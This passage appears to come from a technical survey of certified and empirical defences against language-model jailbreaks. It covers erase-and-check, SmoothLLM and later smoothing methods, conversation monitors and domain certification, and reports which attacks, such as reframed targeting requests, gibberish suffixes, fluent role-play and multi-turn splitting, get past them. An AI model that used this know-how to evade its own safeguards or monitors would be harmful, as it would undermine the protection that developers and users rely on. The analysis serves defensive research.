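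Both scales cover only cybersecurity. AI Frontiers notes a similar imbalance in how Anthropic receives jailbreak reports from outsiders. Researchers can report cybersecurity jailbreaks through an open programme, though without payment, while the programme for chemical, biological and nuclear jailbreaks is closed. AI Frontiers attributes the difference to outside pressure, especially after the suspension, and sees no sign that it reflects the size of the risks.

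### Late 2026

Tests of newer models suggest that protection still varies by subject. On 17 November, the evaluation company Vals published an investigation of whether leading models would help pick military targets. IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra marked at least one potential target in 6% of its responses to simulated drone images. After the researchers reframed the task, it did so in 92%. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share rose from 36% to 82%. In one experiment with altered images, Claude Opus 5.5's refusal rate fell from about 90% to 20%.

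These percentages count responses that marked a target, whether or not the model chose correctly, so they measure how firmly the models refuse rather than how useful the help would be. A simple change of framing overcame most refusals. Vals reports that no separate classifier blocked any of its requests, so refusal training was apparently the only obstacle.

Some of the results involved no jailbreak. Opus 5.5 gave targeting information from real footage of the war in Ukraine without refusing. Anthropic told the news site TechCrunch that such use breaks its rules, that it bans the users responsible and that it is developing more safeguards.

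The best new models look much stronger against prompt injection, at least over a few attempts. In December, the safety company Gray Swan, which Kolter co-founded, launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers with up to 15 attempts compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which anyone can download, 94.3% of the time. The agent swarms, which could make far more attempts, had succeeded against Argon much more often, though on different tasks. An attacker who kept trying would therefore probably succeed more than 2.3% of the time.

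Gray Swan found that sustained pressure also weakens protection against chemical and biological misuse. Biological misuse is the area in which AISI had measured its 40-fold improvement.

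## Erase-and-check: a proof for added text of limited length

The safeguards around Claude and GPT-5.6 are empirical defences, but researchers had proposed a certified one almost three years earlier. In September 2023, two months after Zou and colleagues published their search for attack strings, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) introduced erase-and-check in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, which they describe as the first defence against such attacks with a verifiable guarantee. It relies on the fact that if an attacker disguises a request only by adding text, deleting that text restores the request.

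### The procedure and its proof

The defence needs a safety filter, such as a classifier, and a number *d*, the length of the longest addition it should withstand. Its simplest form works as follows.

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter on the rest. Do the same with the last two tokens deleted, then the last three, and so on up to *d*.
3. Reject the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

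Suppose the mathematics tutor's filter flags "Tell me the answer to question 7". A pupil finds six tokens of gibberish that, when added to the end, make the filter classify the message as harmless. With *d* = 10, one of the versions the program checks is the message without its last six tokens. That version is the original request, so the filter flags it and the program rejects the message.

The general proof is the same argument. Let *P* be a harmful request, *α* the added text and |*α*| its length in tokens. If |*α*| ≤ *d*, one of the shortened versions of *P* + *α* is *P* itself, so the program is at least as likely to reject *P* + *α* as the filter is to flag *P*. Averaged over any collection of harmful requests, this gives

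Pr[erase-and-check rejects *P* + *α*] ≥ Pr[the filter flags *P*], for every *α* with |*α*| ≤ *d*.

The left side covers a very large set of attacks, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ strings of 20 tokens. The right side involves only the original requests, so a developer can calculate the guarantee without generating any attacks.

The proof is stated in terms of tokens, but users type characters. If the added text follows the last word of the request without a space, the end of the request and the start of the added text may merge into one token, as "car" and "pet" would in "carpet". Deleting that token also removes part of the request, so none of the checked versions matches the original request exactly. A developer could avoid this by deleting characters instead of tokens, but would then need more checks to cover the same length of text.

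### Three modes and their cost

Kumar and colleagues call the version above suffix mode, because it covers only text added at the end. Insertion mode covers one unbroken block of up to *d* tokens anywhere in the prompt, so the program must try deleting each block of up to that length. Infusion mode covers up to *d* tokens scattered anywhere in the prompt, so the program must try deleting each set of up to *d* tokens.

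For a prompt of *n* tokens (with *n* larger than *d*), suffix mode takes *d* + 1 checks, including the check of the whole prompt. Insertion mode takes 1 + *nd* − *d*(*d* − 1)/2. Infusion mode takes

1 + *n* + C(*n*, 2) + … + C(*n*, *d*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tokens out of *n*. For a prompt of 30 tokens and *d* = 3, that is 1 + 30 + 435 + 4,060 = 4,526.

| Checks for a 30-token prompt | *d* = 3 | *d* = 20 |
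|---|---|---|
| Suffix mode | 4 | 21 |
| Insertion mode | 88 | 411 |
| Infusion mode | 4,526 | about 1.05 billion |

Thirty tokens is a short message. For a 1,000-token email, suffix mode with *d* = 20 still takes 21 checks, but insertion mode takes 19,811, and infusion mode takes about 167 million even with *d* = 3.

Kumar and colleagues measured running times on one Nvidia A100 chip with two filters. The first was Llama 2, an open language model from Meta, which they instructed to answer "harmful" or "not harmful". The second was DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained as a classifier. The procedure ran up to 20 times faster with DistilBERT than with Llama 2 in suffix mode, and up to 40 times faster in insertion mode. In infusion mode, the procedure with DistilBERT took an average of 0.32 seconds per prompt for *d* = 2, 4.59 seconds for *d* = 4 and 28.11 seconds for *d* = 6.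 They tested Llama 2 only up to *d* = 3 in that mode.

The attacks that Kumar and colleagues knew of at the time all put their added text in one block. The compute-intensive mode protects against attacks that scatter the text, which an attacker facing a suffix-mode defence would have good reason to build.

### Certified accuracy

The theorem implies that the certified accuracy of erase-and-check equals the filter's accuracy on harmful requests with nothing added. Llama 2 flagged 92% of 520 such requests from the set Zou and colleagues made for their attack. DistilBERT flagged all 120 requests that Kumar and colleagues kept out of its training, so its certified accuracy was 100%.

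These figures are the same for every *d* and every mode. A larger *d* adds checks and false positives but does not lower certified accuracy, whereas in randomized smoothing for images, certified accuracy falls as the radius grows.

The 100% comes from a test of only 120 similar requests. Even for requests of the same kind, the true miss rate could be as high as about 2.5% (at 95% confidence). DistilBERT was also trained on 400 other requests from the same collection, which consists mostly of short, blunt commands. Someone who asks for the same information less obviously may get past the filter without adding any text.

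The 92% is an average over 60,000 samples, which Kumar and colleagues used because Llama 2's answers are partly random. The filter could still catch some requests every time and usually miss others, and an attacker will prefer the ones it usually misses. Even if every request had the same 8% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 30 independent attempts would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

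### Why more checks reject more harmless prompts

A harmless prompt passes only if the filter clears every version of it. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts, and its mistakes on different versions are independent, 21 checks would reject 1 − 0.99²¹, or about 19%, of harmless prompts. With 4,526 checks, almost no harmless prompts would pass.

In practice the mistakes are correlated, because two versions that differ by one token usually get the same label. If all 21 versions always got the same label, the rejection rate would stay at 1%. Kumar and colleagues also trained DistilBERT on shortened harmless prompts, so that it learned to treat the fragments as harmless. They instructed Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" if a request was unclear, or too short and incomplete.

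In tests, erase-and-check wrongly rejected few harmless prompts. In suffix mode, with *d* up to 30, it accepted more than 97% of them with Llama 2 and more than 98% with DistilBERT. An earlier version of the paper reported 94% for Llama 2 at *d* = 20. In insertion mode with DistilBERT, acceptance fell from 100% with no deletions to 98.3% at *d* = 10, a loss of two prompts out of 120. In infusion mode with *d* = 6, DistilBERT wrongly rejected one prompt out of 120. A 14-token prompt, about the average length in the test, has 6,476 versions in that mode. If the classifier wrongly flagged each version independently with a probability of even one in 10,000, the procedure would reject nearly half of such prompts.

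The test prompts were easy, though. Kumar and colleagues asked ChatGPT for "safe and useful prompts", and it wrote requests such as explaining supply and demand or describing the life of Marie Curie. Deleting words from these rarely produces anything that looks dangerous. The prompts were also short, at most 33 tokens, so the results don't show how often the procedure would reject a long document.

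Some false positives follow from the guarantee itself. "Please don't tell me the answer to question 7" is a sensible message to the mathematics tutor, but deleting "don't" turns it into a forbidden request. If the filter flags that request, insertion mode must also reject the original message. A better filter can't fix this, because the guarantee covers every short addition, including those that make a harmful request harmless.

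### One flag or a majority

Erase-and-check rejects a prompt if its filter flags the prompt or any shortened version of it, whereas randomized smoothing takes a majority vote. Smoothing has to keep an image's label the same whichever way an attacker wants to change it. Kumar and colleagues guard only against harmful prompts being made to look harmless, since a user has little reason to do the reverse. That assumption suits jailbreaks better than prompt injection, where a stranger could plant an alarming sentence in a web page to get other people's requests rejected.

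To measure the advantage, they worked out the best guarantee that a majority vote over the same shortened versions could give. If the filter flags *s* of the versions of the original request, the longest addition that a vote could cover is at most

min(*s* − 1, ⌊*d*/2⌋) tokens,

where ⌊*d*/2⌋ is half of *d*, rounded down. Suppose *d* = 20, and the filter flags a request when it is complete or missing up to three tokens, but not when it is shorter. Then *s* = 4, and a vote covers additions of at most three tokens. Erase-and-check covers 20, because it needs the filter to recognise only the complete request.

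### Faster versions without the proof

Kumar and colleagues also tested three variants that skip most of the checks and so lose the guarantee. They attacked the DistilBERT filter with a search adapted from Zou and colleagues. With 20 added tokens, the filter on its own labelled every harmful prompt harmless.

- RandEC checks a random sample of the shortened versions. With *d* = 20 and a sample of 30%, it caught more than 90% of the attacked prompts and took less than 0.03 seconds per prompt.
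- GreedyEC finds the token whose deletion raises the filter's harmfulness score most, deletes it and repeats. After nine rounds, it caught more than 94% of the attacked prompts, and it rejected fewer than 4% of harmless ones.
- GradEC gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 and uses the filter's gradient to adjust the weights until the text looks harmful, if it can. It caught 76% after 100 rounds.

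RandEC's result shows how conservative the certificate is. Exactly one shortened version matches the original request, so a 30% sample contains it only 30% of the time. The much higher detection rate means the filter also recognises versions with a few tokens too many or too few.

But the attack strings were optimised to fool the filter on the whole prompt, not the filter and the deletions together. This doesn't matter for the full procedure, because the theorem covers every string of up to *d* tokens. The theorem doesn't cover the three variants, and an adaptive attacker might do much better against them.

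### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem does not apply in any of the following cases.

- The attacker rephrases the request. If they replace or remove even one word, no deletion restores the original.
- The added text is longer than *d* tokens, or sits somewhere that the chosen mode doesn't cover. A role-play story around a request can easily run to hundreds of tokens.
- The filter fails to flag the original request. The theorem then gives no protection for that request, with or without added text.

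Because of the first gap, the proof doesn't cover semantic jailbreaks that reword the request itself. Erase-and-check may still stop some of them, but without a guarantee. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) found that fluent jailbreaks succeeded about as often with erase-and-check (13.16%) as with no defence (13.33%).

An earlier independent test was more favourable. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) developed attacks on undefended models, then ran them against several defences using 100 harmful requests. For erase-and-check, they used suffix lengths of up to 20 and Meta's Llama Guard as the filter. The table gives attack success rates on Vicuna.

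| Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | Erase-and-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish suffix (the search by Zou and colleagues) | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| Request rewritten by another language model | 69% | 69% | 0% |
| Popular handwritten template | 90% | 90% | 1% |
| Handwritten template with a searched suffix | 89% | 88% | 24% |

Chao and colleagues call erase-and-check the most solid of the defences they compared, though they warn that some of them substantially increase running time. Erase-and-check did best on the rewritten requests and the handwritten template, which the theorem generally doesn't cover. Kumar and colleagues designed the certificate for attacks like the gibberish suffixes, yet 17% of those succeeded, and the much simpler perplexity filter did better.

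That is compatible with the theorem, which guarantees only the filter's own accuracy on the original requests. Llama Guard may have missed some of those requests. When Chao and colleagues tested it on the related task of judging whether a jailbreak had worked, it missed 60.9% of the harmful cases. Some suffixes may also have been longer than 20 tokens under the filter's own tokenizer. The attacks were fixed, so an adaptive attacker could probably have raised all of these rates except where the theorem sets a limit.

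### Later certificates

Kumar and colleagues extended insertion mode to several separate blocks of added text. With *k* blocks, the number of versions to check grows roughly as (*nd*)ᵏ, so allowing a second block approximately squares the work. In a trial on 30 harmless prompts with blocks of up to six tokens, allowing two blocks instead of one lowered accuracy and greatly increased the running time. Their certificates do not cover changes to the request itself, and they left that extension to future work.

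Other researchers have since approached such changes with random perturbation instead of exhaustive deletion. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) calculates how far a randomised defence's average score could fall if an attacker can make any change within a chosen distance of the original prompt. It treats this as a knapsack problem, which means choosing the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit, and for which efficient methods exist. *CluCERT* addresses attacks that replace words with synonyms. It argues that earlier certificates based on deleting words guarantee too little and require too many samples, and it discards random variants whose meaning has drifted too far. Synonym certificates narrow one gap in erase-and-check, but only for changes to individual words.

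## SmoothLLM and its successors: proofs by random perturbation

Erase-and-check takes a great deal of computation when the added text can sit anywhere in the prompt. A month after Kumar and colleagues published it, *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) proposed altering the prompt at random instead of trying every deletion, much as randomized smoothing adds noise to an image. The paper also derived a formula for the probability that the defence stops an attack. The formula depends on an assumption about how fragile the attack is, and later researchers have tried to weaken, avoid or test that assumption.

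### Altered copies and a vote

The gibberish strings that Zou and colleagues' search produces are easy to disrupt by changing some of their characters. The strings succeeded 98% of the time against Vicuna and about half the time against Llama 2 when the models had no defence. When Robey and colleagues randomly altered a tenth of the characters in each string, the success rate fell below 1% for some kinds of alteration.

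SmoothLLM exploits this weakness without having to find the string. It works as follows.

1. Make *N* copies of the prompt.
2. In each copy, alter a share *q* of the characters at random. The program can replace scattered characters, insert new ones or overwrite one unbroken stretch.
3. Have the model answer every copy, and have a judge label each reply as jailbroken or not.
4. If more than half of the replies are jailbroken, return one of them. Otherwise, return one of the other replies.

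The simplest judges only check for set phrases, such as the opening words of a reply that agrees to help. They can distinguish an answer from a refusal but not a harmful answer from a harmless one, so the system has to return an answer when most copies get one, even though the judge has labelled it as jailbroken. A judge that reliably recognised harmful replies could block them without a vote.

### What the vote adds

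Let *α* be the probability that a single altered copy defeats the attack. The program alters each copy independently, so the number of copies that defeat the attack follows the same rule as the number of heads in *N* tosses of a biased coin. A tie counts in the defence's favour, which gives

Pr[the defence succeeds] = ∑ C(*N*, *t*) *α*ᵗ (1 − *α*)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over *t* from ⌈*N*/2⌉ to *N*,

where ⌈*N*/2⌉ is half of *N*, rounded up. With ten copies, at least five must defeat the attack.

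| Chance that one altered copy defeats the attack (*α*) | Chance that ten copies do |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | under 0.01% |
| 0.3 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 0.7 | 95% |
| 0.9 | over 99.9% |

With ten altered copies, the vote protects the model better than a single altered copy would only when *α* is above about 0.4. Below that, the vote weakens the defence.

SmoothLLM also makes new random changes for each message, so an attacker who fails can try the same prompt again.

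### The assumption behind the formula

To calculate *α*, Robey and colleagues assume that the attacker has added a *k*-unstable string to a harmful request. This means that the jailbreak fails if at least *k* of the string's characters have changed, and succeeds if fewer have. They then calculate how often random alterations change at least *k* of those characters.

Suppose the prompt has *m* characters, of which *m*ₛ belong to the string, and the program replaces *M* of them at random. The probability that exactly *i* of the replacements fall in the string is

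C(*m*ₛ, *i*) × C(*m* − *m*ₛ, *M* − *i*) / C(*m*, *M*).

(The original paper has C(*M*, *i*) as the first factor, which appears to be a misprint.) A random replacement sometimes matches the old character, so each term must also be multiplied by the probability that at least *k* of the *i* characters changed. Summing these products for every *i* from *k* upwards gives *α*.

In the Llama 2 tests, the average prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the string. Suppose *k* = 8 and the alphabet has 100 characters. If the program replaces 10% of the prompt, or 16 characters, about nine of them will usually be in the string. Then *α* is about 0.78, and ten copies stop the attack 99% of the time. If the program replaces 5%, or eight characters, all eight must be in the string and each replacement must differ from the original character. Then *α* is less than 0.01, and the defence almost never works.

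The guarantee therefore depends on *k*, which the developer doesn't know and the attacker can influence. In randomized smoothing for images, the program computes the certified radius from the votes on the original image, and the proof covers every change within that radius. SmoothLLM's proof covers only strings known to fail when altered, so it doesn't apply if an attacker finds a string that withstands more alteration.

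Robey and colleagues call the assumption a simplification and cite the fragility of known attack strings as evidence for it, but nobody had optimised those strings to survive random changes.

### How well it worked

SmoothLLM reduced the gibberish attack's success rate to below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama 2 when it used more than six copies and replaced scattered characters. Even two copies helped a lot, since both have to be jailbroken for the attack to succeed. With two copies and 10% of characters replaced, the success rate fell from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3.1% on Llama 2.

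Robey and colleagues also tested SmoothLLM against PAIR, an attack in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a request to persuade another to comply. PAIR's prompts are fluent, so they don't depend on an exact sequence of characters. SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5, but only by half on Vicuna and GPT-4.

They also ran an adaptive attack. A gradient search cannot work directly through random character changes, so they attacked an approximate version of SmoothLLM and tried the resulting strings on the real one. These strings did no better than ordinary ones. Athalye and colleagues had broken several image defences with approximations, so the result is some evidence in SmoothLLM's favour, though this approximation may have been poor.

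The defence multiplies the number of model runs by *N*, and the altered prompts are harder for the model to understand. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, altering 5% of the characters in 20 copies lowered Llama 2's score from 76.7% to 70.3% and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 71.9%. On other tests, larger alterations lowered scores further. With 20% of the characters changed, the model often replied that the question made no sense, and some judges wrongly counted that as a jailbreak.

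### A certificate that allows for survivors

In November 2025, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, showed that the original assumption rarely holds exactly. They altered more and more characters in successful attacks on Llama 2 and Vicuna and measured how many still worked. The success rate fell quickly and then levelled off above zero. For the gibberish attack on Llama 2, with scattered replacements, it approximately followed

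success rate = 0.292 × e^(−0.376*k*) + 0.013,

where *k* is the number of altered characters. On this curve about 1.3% of attacks survive however many characters change, so no value of *k* makes the assumption true.

They therefore call a string (*k*, *ε*)-unstable if the jailbreak succeeds with probability at most *ε* once at least *k* of its characters have changed. Setting *ε* to zero gives back the original guarantee against those changes. The new bound is

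*α* ≥ (1 − *ε*) × Pr[at least *k* alterations fall in the string].

Kumarappan and Mehrotra consider a company that wants to stop the gibberish attack on Llama 2 at least 95% of the time. If it accepts *ε* = 0.05, the curve gives *k* = 6. In a prompt of 240 characters with a string of 100, the program alters 24 characters. At least six of them fall in the string about 98% of the time, so *α* is at least 0.93. They suggest ten copies, but by the formula, ten would succeed more than 99.99% of the time and two would be enough to reach 95%.

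Those figures are too optimistic if some strings survive alteration much better than others. The curve is an average over many attacks, while the formula requires the value of *ε* for the particular string in the prompt. Suppose 5% of strings survive every alteration and the rest survive none. The average is still 5%, but no number of copies will stop the strings that survive. The defence then stops 95% of strings, and an attacker who uses only the other 5% always succeeds.

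Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence, and they acknowledge that developers would have to measure the curve again for each model and attack. They tested only two models, each with seven billion parameters. PAIR's success rate fell more slowly than the gibberish attack's and levelled off at a higher rate, so a certificate against PAIR would need a larger *k* or a larger *ε*.

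### Hiding tokens

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a different kind of certificate, which requires no assumption about how fragile an attack is. The system hides some of the user's tokens at random, and the model decides from the rest whether to refuse. The system repeats this many times and follows the majority decision. The hidden tokens keep their places in the sequence, but the model can't read them. The developer's instructions always stay visible. Cheng and colleagues also train the model on partly hidden prompts so that it learns to decide from fragments.

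If an attacker changes *r* of the *n* tokens in a request, and each copy shows *s* tokens, the share of copies that show none of the changes is

*ρ* = C(*n* − *r*, *s*) / C(*n*, *s*).

The model receives the same text in those copies as it would have without the attack, so its decisions on them can't change. In the worst case, the attacker controls all the other copies.

Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens and each copy shows 20 of them. If the attacker changes two tokens, 64% of the copies show neither, so the attacker can turn at most 36% of all votes from "refuse" to "comply". Refusals are guaranteed to keep their majority only if they start with more than 50% + 36% = 86% of the votes. If the attacker changes five tokens, only 32% of the copies show none of them, and even a unanimous vote to refuse could be overturned.

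| Tokens changed | Copies untouched | Refusals needed before the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | over 70% |
| 2 | 64% | over 86% |
| 3 | 51% | over 99% |
| 5 | 32% | no guarantee possible |

This certificate is much closer to the one for images. The developer can measure the vote on the original request, and the proof then covers every replacement of up to *r* tokens. But the guarantee holds for only a few changed tokens. The proof also compares texts of equal length, while the gibberish attack adds a string that may be 20 tokens long. The certificate can also force false positives. If it covers one changed token and the system refuses "How do I open his car without the key?", the system must also refuse the same question about "my car".

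Cheng and colleagues report much larger guarantees, but these do not follow from their proof. With two possible decisions, the proof requires the original share of refusals to exceed 1.5 − *ρ*, as in the example. The printed theorem requires only that it exceed 1 − *ρ*, which ensures that some refusals remain but not that they are the majority. When each copy shows 70% of the tokens, a single changed token appears in 70% of copies, so the proof can't certify even one change. For that setting, the paper reports an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens against the gibberish attack. Even the printed condition could certify at most seven changed tokens with the 100,000 copies they sampled.

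In tests on Llama 3 8B, the gibberish attack's success rate fell from 84.2% to 1.2% when each copy showed 70% of the tokens. The success rates of two attacks that write more natural prompts fell from about 70% to 1.5% or less. These results are encouraging evidence for an empirical defence, but other figures in the paper are inconsistent. Accuracy on harmless questions is 94.1% in one table and 67.9% in another, for the same setting and apparently the same test.

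Showing the model fewer tokens would allow a small but real guarantee, but it would also reduce the model's accuracy. On the general-knowledge test in the second table, accuracy was 48.6% with 20% of the tokens visible, compared with 68.3% with 90% visible.

### Altering and repairing

Other researchers kept SmoothLLM's vote and changed how the program alters the copies. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces the random character changes with rewrites that preserve the meaning, such as paraphrases and summaries. The model can read these more easily than text full of errors. A small network can learn which kind of rewrite to use for each prompt.

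In May 2026, Lin, Niu and colleagues combined the two approaches in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*. Their program randomly alters characters or words in copies of the prompt, then repairs each copy with one of seven operations, including spell-checking, translating and paraphrasing. The model answers the repaired copies. If most replies are refusals, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise, the system answers the original prompt.

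The "guarantee" in the title concerns the vote. Lin and colleagues prove that the defence succeeds with probability at least 1 − *ε* if

*α* ≥ 1/2 + √( ln(1/*ε*) / (2*N*) ).

Here *ε* is the chance that the whole defence fails. For ten copies and a 95% success rate, the condition requires *α* to be at least 0.89, while the exact sum requires only about 0.70. Adding copies lowers the requirement towards one half but never below it. The theorem doesn't establish that *α* is high enough for any particular attack.

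They assume that *α* rises by at least a fixed amount for each additional share of the prompt that the program alters. This is plausible for a gibberish jailbreak, but *α* might hardly rise for a fluent one whose meaning survives the changes.

Their tests directly compare several defences. The table gives attack success rates on Vicuna, except in the last column, which gives the share of harmless instructions that the model followed correctly. The attacks were fixed except in the fourth column, where PAIR could work directly against each defended system. AutoDAN-Turbo is an automated attack that combines different jailbreak strategies. Both newer methods learn which rewrites to use.

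| Defence | Gibberish | PAIR | Adaptive PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | – | 80% | 38.1% |
| Perplexity filter | 0% | 96% | 98% | 80% | 37.7% |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 6% | 12% | 37% | 19.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 60% | 52% | 19.8% |
| Semantic smoothing | 2.2% | 22% | 28% | 44% | 35.4% |
| Disrupt-and-rectify | 0% | 20% | 22% | 38% | 36.7% |

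Disrupt-and-rectify struck the best balance between blocking attacks and preserving usefulness in these tests. Erase-and-check stopped more of the fluent attacks, but both it and SmoothLLM roughly halved the model's success on harmless instructions. Kumar and colleagues found a much smaller loss for erase-and-check, using short, easy prompts.

Even the best compromise let 38% of AutoDAN-Turbo's attacks through. The adaptive test used only PAIR because a gradient search can't run through the rewriting steps. Nasr and colleagues' automated searches used reinforcement learning, did not need those gradients, and would be a harder test.

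### An audit with fluent jailbreaks

In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues asked whether the assumptions behind such defences hold for semantic jailbreaks. They collected 100 fluent prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit and GitHub, and ran them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Before looking at the data, they wrote down which assumption each defence relies on and what they expected to see if that assumption failed.

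They expected that a role-play story would survive SmoothLLM's changes to a few characters, because the model would still understand it. In the formula, this means *k* is larger than the number of characters SmoothLLM changes, so *α* is close to zero for a prompt that works on the undefended model. They also expected that erase-and-check would not uncover a plain harmful request by deleting the end of the prompt, because the whole text disguises the request.

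The table shows the average attack success rate across all six models and the individual rates for three of them. Self-denoised smoothing hides 30% of the tokens in each copy and has the model fill them in before the vote.

| Defence | Six-model average | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.33% | 24% | 56% | 0% |
| SmoothLLM | 15.17% | 38% | 49% | 4% |
| Erase-and-check | 13.16% | 20% | 43% | 11% |
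| Self-denoised smoothing | 10.66% | 36% | 28% | 0% |
| Semantic smoothing | 16.00% | 32% | 62.5% | 1.5% |
| Perplexity filter | 11.53% | 11% | 52% | 1.2% |

No defence reduced the average attack success rate by more than 2.67 percentage points. With erase-and-check, the rate was 13.16% whether the method could delete up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. In 3,000 tests, no prompt had a high enough perplexity to trigger the perplexity filter, although a cruder check on the text stopped some. The methods that rewrite or fill in the prompt tended to preserve the jailbreak. If 70% of a role-play story is visible, a model can often guess the rest.

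These results do not refute the theorems, because the prompts in the audit met neither theorem's condition. Robey and colleagues assumed that an attack depends on a string that breaks after *k* changes, and Kumar and colleagues assumed that deleting a short addition restores a request that the filter recognises. A developer who advertised either defence as "certified" without stating its condition would still mislead users, since these prompts were freely available online.

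### How much the audit proves

The audit's strongest claim is that defences can make models less safe. In 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defence, attacks succeeded more often than on the same model without a defence. The largest increase was on Phi-4, where the success rate rose from 24% to 38% with SmoothLLM. Pratap and colleagues suggest that random errors disturb the wording on which a model's refusals depend. Jain and colleagues had seen a similar effect when they split tokens into smaller pieces. The vote could add to the problem, because it discards occasional refusals when most copies of a prompt get an answer.

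However, four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without a defence. The attack success rates for these models could only stay at zero or rise, and they account for seven of the 11 increases. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 0% to 11% with erase-and-check, which only blocks prompts and so can't make a model more willing to answer. Random variation in the replies, grading errors or a fault in the set-up must explain that increase, and could also explain much of Phi-4's.

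Phi-4's increase is statistically significant on its own (*p* ≈ 0.03), but Pratap and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons. Their test also treated the defended and undefended results as independent, although both came from the same 100 prompts.

The original erase-and-check procedure rejects a prompt if the filter flags any shortened version of it. Yet the audit counts 91 missed jailbreaks among tests in which every shortened version was "unsafe". Either "unsafe" here means something other than flagged by the filter, or the audit used a different procedure.

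The study is a preprint with a small set of prompts, and its attackers did not know which defence they faced or adapt to it. Adaptive attackers would probably have done better, so the study probably overstates how strong the defences are. There is good evidence that these defences give little protection against ordinary fluent jailbreaks, but much weaker evidence that they do harm.

### Conversation monitors

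Pratap and colleagues also tested monitors that follow a whole conversation, which is the natural defence when an attacker splits a harmful request into several innocent-looking questions. They gave each message a score *ℓᵢ* that is positive if the message looks more typical of an attack than of harmless use, and negative otherwise. The monitor keeps a running total,

*Gᵢ* = max(0, *Gᵢ*₋₁ + *ℓᵢ*),

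and stops the conversation when the total reaches a threshold. Harmless messages pull the total back towards zero, while a series of suspicious ones pushes it up.

Statisticians have proved that, in the worst case, this rule detects a change about as quickly as any rule with the same false alarm rate. The proof requires scores that average below zero in harmless conversations and above zero once an attack has begun.

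In 6,000 four-turn conversations, 2,526 attacks succeeded, and the monitor raised an alarm in only 306 of those (12.1%). It raised an alarm slightly more often, 15.1% of the time, in conversations without a successful jailbreak. Each message looked harmless by itself, so the scores did not rise as the proof requires.

The monitor's developers had reported a 93% success rate on their own benchmark but had not specified a rule for adding up the scores. Pratap and colleagues chose this rule themselves, so their result may not apply to the monitor as its developers used it. They also ran no four-turn attacks without the monitor, so the 42.1% success rate can't show how much protection, if any, it gave. The rate does show that a model's refusal of single prompts is a poor guide to its resistance to longer attacks. Of the four-turn attacks, 75.7% succeeded against DeepSeek-R1, which had refused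 all 100 single prompts without a defence.

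## Domain certification: a bound on what the model can output

The certificates for erase-and-check and SmoothLLM cover only certain changes to a prompt, so they don't cover a jailbreak that rewords the whole request. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, certify the model's answers instead. Their guarantee holds for every prompt, including fluent jailbreaks and attacks not yet invented.

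Domain certification is designed for services that should discuss only one subject, such as a health service's chatbot for simple medical questions. In the paper's example, a user asks this chatbot for help with tax fraud and it declines. When the user adds a few odd symbols to the request, the chatbot gives a five-point plan. The health service then pays to answer requests unrelated to medicine, and its reputation suffers if the exchange becomes public.

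### The guarantee

Let *M*(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the service answers the prompt *x* with exactly the text *y*. The service has a certificate for *y* at level *ε* if

*M*(*y*|*x*) ≤ *ε*, for every prompt *x*.

A domain certificate extends this to a set *F* of forbidden texts. It guarantees that no prompt can raise the probability of any single text in *F* above *ε*.

*F* need not contain every off-topic text. Emde and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone would want to extract a text and whether it could do harm. The answer to both is no for "The sky is blue" repeated three times, so the health service can leave it out of *F*. A love poem is harmless, but the service might forbid it because people who want free poems could run up its costs.

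Nobody can list every forbidden text, so Emde and colleagues check the certificate on a finite collection of off-subject texts. The bound for each text in the collection is proven, but a forbidden text outside it could have a higher bound.

### How VALID works

Their algorithm, VALID, uses two models. The main model, *L*, is an ordinary capable language model. The guide model, *G*, is much smaller and is trained only on data about the permitted subject.

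1. The main model reads the prompt *x* and writes a candidate answer *y*, which is *N* tokens long.
2. The program calculates *L*(*y*|*x*), the probability that the main model gives this answer to this prompt. It also calculates *G*(*y*), the probability that the guide gives the same text without seeing the prompt.
3. The program returns the answer if log₂( *L*(*y*|*x*) / *G*(*y*) ) ≤ *kN*, where the operator chooses *k*.
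4. Otherwise, it discards the answer and starts again. After *T* failed tries, it declines the request.

The limit grows with *N* because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so even small differences in token probability between the models multiply over a long answer. With *k* = 3, the main model's probability can average up to 2³ = 8 times the guide's per token.

The bound follows directly from the acceptance rule. Take any prompt *x* and any text *y*. If *L*(*y*|*x*) is greater than 2ᵏᴺ*G*(*y*), the program always rejects *y*, so the service never returns it. If not, each try produces *y* with a probability of at most 2ᵏᴺ*G*(*y*). The program makes at most *T* tries, so in both cases

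*M*(*y*|*x*) ≤ *T* × 2ᵏᴺ × *G*(*y*).

The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side, so an attacker cannot raise the bound by changing it.
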